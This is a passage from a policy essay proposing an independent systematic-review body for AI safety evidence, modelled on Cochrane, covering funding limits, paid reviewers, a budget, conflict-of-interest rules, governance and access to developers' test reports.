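In Barcelona in 2003, Cynthia Mulrow also suggested a common account, but companies would have paid into it voluntarily and could have stopped. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, has the same problem. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board depends on Meta to top up the trust.

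An AI safety review body should accept money from a compulsory levy if one becomes available. A company that has to pay can't threaten to withdraw its money, although it can lobby lawmakers to lower the rate. Until then, the best option is probably grants from several governments and foundations, with none giving more than a quarter of the total. Each grant agreement should guarantee that the body's findings are published. The Welsh Government has a similar agreement with the Wales Centre for Public Policy, which publishes its findings however they reflect on government policy, according to the Institute for Government.

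Foundations may have their own stake in AI. The Alignment Journal's organisers say that their philanthropic funders will influence how the journal develops. The organisers also expect many current and former employees of frontier developers to become donors, and would consider taking their money. Such gifts can amount to indirect company funding, since the donors' wealth may depend on the company's share price.

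An AI safety review body should set its funding rules before anyone offers a grant, instead of leaving hard cases to a panel as Cochrane does. It could refuse gifts from developers' current employees and from people with large direct holdings in a developer, and publish each donor's AI investments and the amount and conditions of each grant. Donors whose money comes from the same company should count as one funder. These rules would exclude some of the most willing donors, so the body could afford to adopt them only if it were cheap to run.

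### Paying the authors

Cochrane relied on unpaid authors, which gave it far more reviewers than it could have employed. But they left between a fifth and a quarter of planned reviews unfinished or very late, and never updated most of the rest. Delay would do more damage in AI safety. A two-year review that began in October 2024 would appear now, and most of its studies would describe models that developers have since replaced.

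AI safety researchers would also have less reason to volunteer, because a new body could not offer the career benefits of publishing with Cochrane.

The Alignment Journal intends to pay even its referees. *An alignment journal features and policies* suggests $500–2,000 per report, with bonuses for speed and quality. The organisers first tried smaller payments, about $850 per paper, for a conference's proceedings. Referees sent their first reports promptly but were slower to respond afterwards. The trial had no unpaid group for comparison, so it is weak evidence that payment makes referees faster.

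The organisers also warn that payment may weaken people's willingness to help for its own sake, and that referees may suspect editors of paying more for reports they like. They note that many government employees, including most staff of the UK AI Security Institute, could not accept the money.

Salaries would avoid some of these problems because nobody would have to set a price on each report. The body should employ a small group of reviewers, buy part of other researchers' time from their universities, and require updates in everyone's contract. It could still use volunteers for smaller jobs, such as checking a sample of screening decisions. Paying authors would limit it to perhaps a dozen new reviews a year, so it would have to choose its questions carefully instead of reviewing whatever interested the people who volunteered.

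### A budget, and what happens when a funder leaves

According to its accounts, Cochrane spent a little under £80,000 on staff and contractors for each of its 89 employees in 2024. AI researchers are likely to cost more, so the budget below assumes £100,000 for a full-time person.

The nearest documented figure for the labour in a review comes from *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Six people each spent about a day a week for three months examining DeepMind's, which is roughly four months of full-time work for one person. A systematic review requires finding and appraising many studies, so the budget allows twice as much.

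| Yearly cost | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 12 new reviews | 8 months of one person's work each | £800,000 |
| Updates of 12 earlier reviews | 2 months of one person's work each | £200,000 |
| A director, two editors, a search specialist and a statistician | Five full-time posts | £500,000 |
| Referees for 12 protocols and 12 reviews | $3,000 each, the average that the Alignment Journal considers reasonable | £55,000 |
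| Office, software, legal advice and audit | Assumption | £250,000 |
| Total | | About £1.8 million |

That comes to £150,000 for each new review, somewhat more than a Cochrane review costs even when unpaid time is counted. The labour estimate is the least certain figure. If a new review took 16 months of work instead of eight, the total would rise to £2.6 million.

Governments and charities already spend more than this on related work. A project led by Queen's University Belfast to speed up evidence synthesis for governments has £11.5 million, according to ECEHH's *£11.5m project will use AI to transform global policymaking* (2025). That would fund the review body for more than six years.

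Now suppose the body holds £900,000 in reserve, enough for six months, and loses its largest funder:

| What happens | Income lost each year | How long the reserve lasts without cuts | Cuts that would balance the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A funder that gave 60% leaves | £1.08 million | 10 months | All new reviews, all updates and some central costs |
| A funder that gave 25% leaves | £450,000 | 2 years | 7 of the 12 new reviews |
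| Two funders that gave 25% each leave together | £900,000 | 1 year | All new reviews and about £45,000 of other costs |

With a 25% limit on each funder's share, the body could lose its largest funder and still keep its central staff, update its old reviews and publish five new ones a year. If one funder provided much more than that, losing it might leave the body unable to do most of this work. But the limit protects the body only if its funders are unlikely to leave at the same time. Two foundations with their money in AI shares could both cut their grants after a fall in the market, so one foundation and one government would be a safer pair.

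Cochrane built up much of its financial reserve in a single good year. A new body funded by grants may never have such a year, so its first funders should provide a reserve at the start.

### Which ties should count?

Many AI publications rely on authors to disclose their interests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), for instance, states that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to developers and governments, and that several of the paper's recommendations could expand the market for its services. The disclosure is frank, but readers still can't tell what a team without that interest would have recommended. Testing companies have a stake, as developers do, so a review of whether outside testing works should treat them as Cochrane treats drug makers.

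Cochrane's rule requires more than disclosure. It bars companies' employees from review teams and requires two-thirds of a team, including the first and last authors, to have no relevant financial ties. The same rule would affect more people in AI than in medicine, because each frontier developer has an interest in almost every question about AI safety, while a payment from one drug company matters only for reviews of certain treatments.

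Suppose six people want to review whether the safeguards that make models refuse dangerous requests hold up against determined users:

| Author | Tie | Status under Cochrane's rule |
|---|---|---|
| First | None | Free of conflicts |
| Second | A salary from a developer | Cannot be an author |
| Third | Shares in a developer she left four years ago | Has a conflict |
| Fourth | A research grant from a developer, which he controls | Has a conflict |
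| Fifth | Free access to a developer's model for her own experiments | Unclear |
| Last | None | Free of conflicts |

The team fails because of the second author. If a statistician with no ties replaces her, the result depends on whether the fifth author's free model access counts as a conflict. Cochrane wrote its rules for drugs and devices, and the nearest equivalent to free model access is a company's gift of drugs for a trial. A researcher who accepts the drugs but keeps full control of the trial can still lead a Cochrane review. If free model access is treated the same way, four of the six authors are free of conflicts and the team passes. If it counts as a conflict, only three are, and the team fails.

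Free access to a developer's models should count as a conflict of interest if the developer can withdraw it at will or has a right to approve what the researcher publishes, because a researcher who writes a critical review could then lose the access she needs for her next experiment. It need not count if any qualified researcher can get the same access on published terms.

The rule on shares should be stricter than Cochrane's. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on frontier AI hold equity in the companies that build it. Kalkar and colleagues support barring evaluators from assessing a company in which they or their immediate family directly own shares. A review body should do the same for authors, with an exception for pension funds and other broad investments. If someone without ties also replaced the third author, the team would pass with four out of six even if free access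 counted.

The fourth author's grant would be harder to classify if it came through a public fund. Anthropic and OpenAI both help fund the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which has awarded its first 60 grants. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research AI alignment* that its money does not influence which projects receive funding. A developer has much less influence over a researcher if it did not choose her and cannot stop her grant. She should declare such a grant but could count as free of conflicts unless she is the first or last author. That exception is needed because she may still hope for money from the next round.

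The usual objection to strict rules, that few qualified people lack ties to developers, is partly right. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors, who often share friends and ideas about which risks matter. But the International AI Safety Report lists no writer employed by a frontier developer, so a review body can find capable authors who work elsewhere. Each team could include some statisticians, search specialists or people who have reviewed medical evidence. They would make mistakes about AI that an insider would catch, so developers' employees should be able to correct facts in a draft through public comments.

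Cochrane's 36-month wait for former employees may be too long for a field as small as AI safety. The review body could keep it for first and last authors and start with 12 months for the others.

### Who should run it?

Cochrane's members elect most of its trustees. AI developers employ many of the people who would want to join a similar body for AI safety, so their staff could end up choosing its board. Cochrane refuses membership to company employees, but doing the same in AI safety would deny a large part of the field a vote. A small appointed board seems safer. *Who Can Say No?* suggests one seat each for AI safety research, a field such as public health with experience of holding people to account, institutional investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI. Only one of the five members would then come from the field under review.

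An appointed board can become a group of friends who choose one another. Fixed terms and an outside panel to select new members would help prevent this. The board should control the budget and appoint the chief editor, but it should have no power to change or delay a review.

An AI safety review body should set its rules on conduct before its first dispute. Cochrane had relied for years on an unclear policy when its board split 6–5 over Gøtzsche's expulsion. An AI body will attract people with strong public opinions, and it should tell them from the start when they may speak for it. It also needs penalties short of expulsion and someone outside the dispute to hear the case. The Alignment Journal has a modest version of this, in which an advisory board member can act as ombudsman for complaints against editors.

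The journal's boards are a less suitable model. One of its senior editors leads a team at Google DeepMind, and one of its advisers works at OpenAI. A review body should keep developers' staff off its boards, though including them may be sensible for a journal that wants companies' researchers to submit papers.

Cochrane's loose network of groups grew quickly, but its standards were uneven, and funders could close parts of it without asking Cochrane. A body with a dozen or so staff doesn't need such a network and should employ its core reviewers directly. But it should copy Cochrane's recent separation of editing from writing. Two editors would be enough for this, with one advising a team and the other deciding whether to publish.

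*Who Can Say No?* also proposes that its foundation close after two years if no laboratory or fund has taken part. A deadline is a good idea, because organisations tend to outlive their usefulness, but this one would give laboratories and funds too much power, since they could close the foundation by refusing to take part. A review body should instead close if it fails to finish its reviews, keep them current or find anyone who uses them.

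### Getting hold of the evidence

Cochrane could not force Roche to hand over the full reports of its Tamiflu trials, and its reviewers waited four years for them. AI developers can hide more than Roche could, because drug regulators hold their own records of many trials, while a developer can test a model privately and withhold a bad result, with no outside record that the test took place.

Developers don't hold all the evidence. Outside researchers can experiment on any model that the public can use, and organisations that use AI know things about its effects that developers may not. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that often nobody collects this information, and outsiders can't test unreleased models.

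New audit laws may help reviewers less than they hope. Kalkar and colleagues propose a scheme in which the audited company and an oversight body would see each full audit report, and the public would get a short statement of the audit's scope, result and limits. Reviewers who saw only that statement would be little better off than the Tamiflu reviewers were before Roche released its full reports. Any law that creates such audits should give a review body access to the full reports, under the same security rules that apply to the auditors.

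Kalkar and colleagues make other suggestions for testers that would also suit reviewers. Testers would record their plan before they begin and justify any later change, as Cochrane's authors do with their protocols. If a company objected to a request for information, it would have to propose an alternative, and an independent authority would settle the dispute. Testers could also conclude that the evidence was insufficient, so a company would gain nothing by withholding it.

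Without waiting for a law requiring disclosure, a review body could refuse to call a safety claim well supported unless the developer had released the full test report. It could also publish every request it made and every reply, as the Tamiflu reviewers did. Each review should list any missing reports, because otherwise a developer that shared its failures would look worse than one that shared nothing.

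The next step would be a public register where developers list each important safety test before they run it. Reviewers could then tell which tests had results they had not seen. Developers might not register tests voluntarily, but governments could require it of any developer whose products they buy.

Some reports contain details that nobody should publish, such as how a model helped with a step towards a biological weapon. Readers would have to take findings based on those details partly on trust. The body could reduce this problem by having a second team read the same confidential material and say publicly whether it agrees with the findings.

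### Would the reviews be worth having?

#### Results that age quickly

Even in medicine, reviews can be out of date by the time they appear. The New Republic reports that this often happened to accelerated reviews early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Ella Flemyng, who leads editorial policy at Cochrane, told the magazine that the present way of doing reviews is "not sustainable". In AI, the tests go out of date as well as the models. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, which found that 29 no longer distinguished well between the best models. The problem affected 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old, but also 42.9% of those less than two years old.

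Reviewers can reduce the problem by choosing questions that stay relevant for longer. A finding that one model refused 98% of dangerous requests loses most of its value when the developer replaces the model. If reviewers instead ask whether a training method keeps working as models become more capable, old results remain useful as part of the trend. Every conclusion should state which models it covers and when the reviewers last searched for studies. If a team cannot keep a review current, its editors should label it as out of date, which Cochrane failed to do promptly with its review of exercise for chronic fatigue syndrome.

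#### Studies that don't fit together

Ulurmak and Kurban did not pool their 373 studies, because the studies used different benchmarks, assumptions about attackers and ways of judging success. A simple calculation shows how misleading an average could be. If an attempt to get round a model's safeguards succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

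$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p = 0.05$, an attacker succeeds 5% of the time with one attempt and 92% of the time with 50. Two research teams could therefore report 5% and 92% for the same model and both be right. Pooling also requires a measure of each result's uncertainty. A review that Ulurmak and Kurban cite found that only 16% of 445 articles on benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

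A systematic review doesn't have to include a meta-analysis. For each attack, Ulurmak and Kurban recorded the model, the number of attempts, the attacker's access and the method of judging success, where the study gave them. They then checked whether studies done under similar conditions agreed. A review body could do this for one question at a time and publish a list of the details that future studies need to report before anyone can pool their results.

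Ulurmak and Kurban offer their protocol on request and suggest adding independent duplicate screening in future updates. A permanent body could also be more rigorous by requiring a published protocol and duplicate screening, as Cochrane normally does.

#### Whether existing reports are enough

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel already summarise the evidence for governments, and a third body would compete with them for the same few experts. But neither does systematic reviews, so a review body could give them detailed answers to narrow questions, as Cochrane does for the WHO's guidelines.

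A pilot would be the best way to find out whether governments need an AI safety review body. Cochrane's founders had a large set of finished reviews before anyone paid for a centre. On the budget above, three AI safety reviews, an editor and a search specialist would cost about £400,000. At least one of the reviews should depend heavily on developers' unpublished tests, to see what the developers would hand over. The organisers could then compare each review with the International AI Safety Report's conclusions on the same question. If the reviews only repeated those conclusions, the case for a permanent body would be weak.
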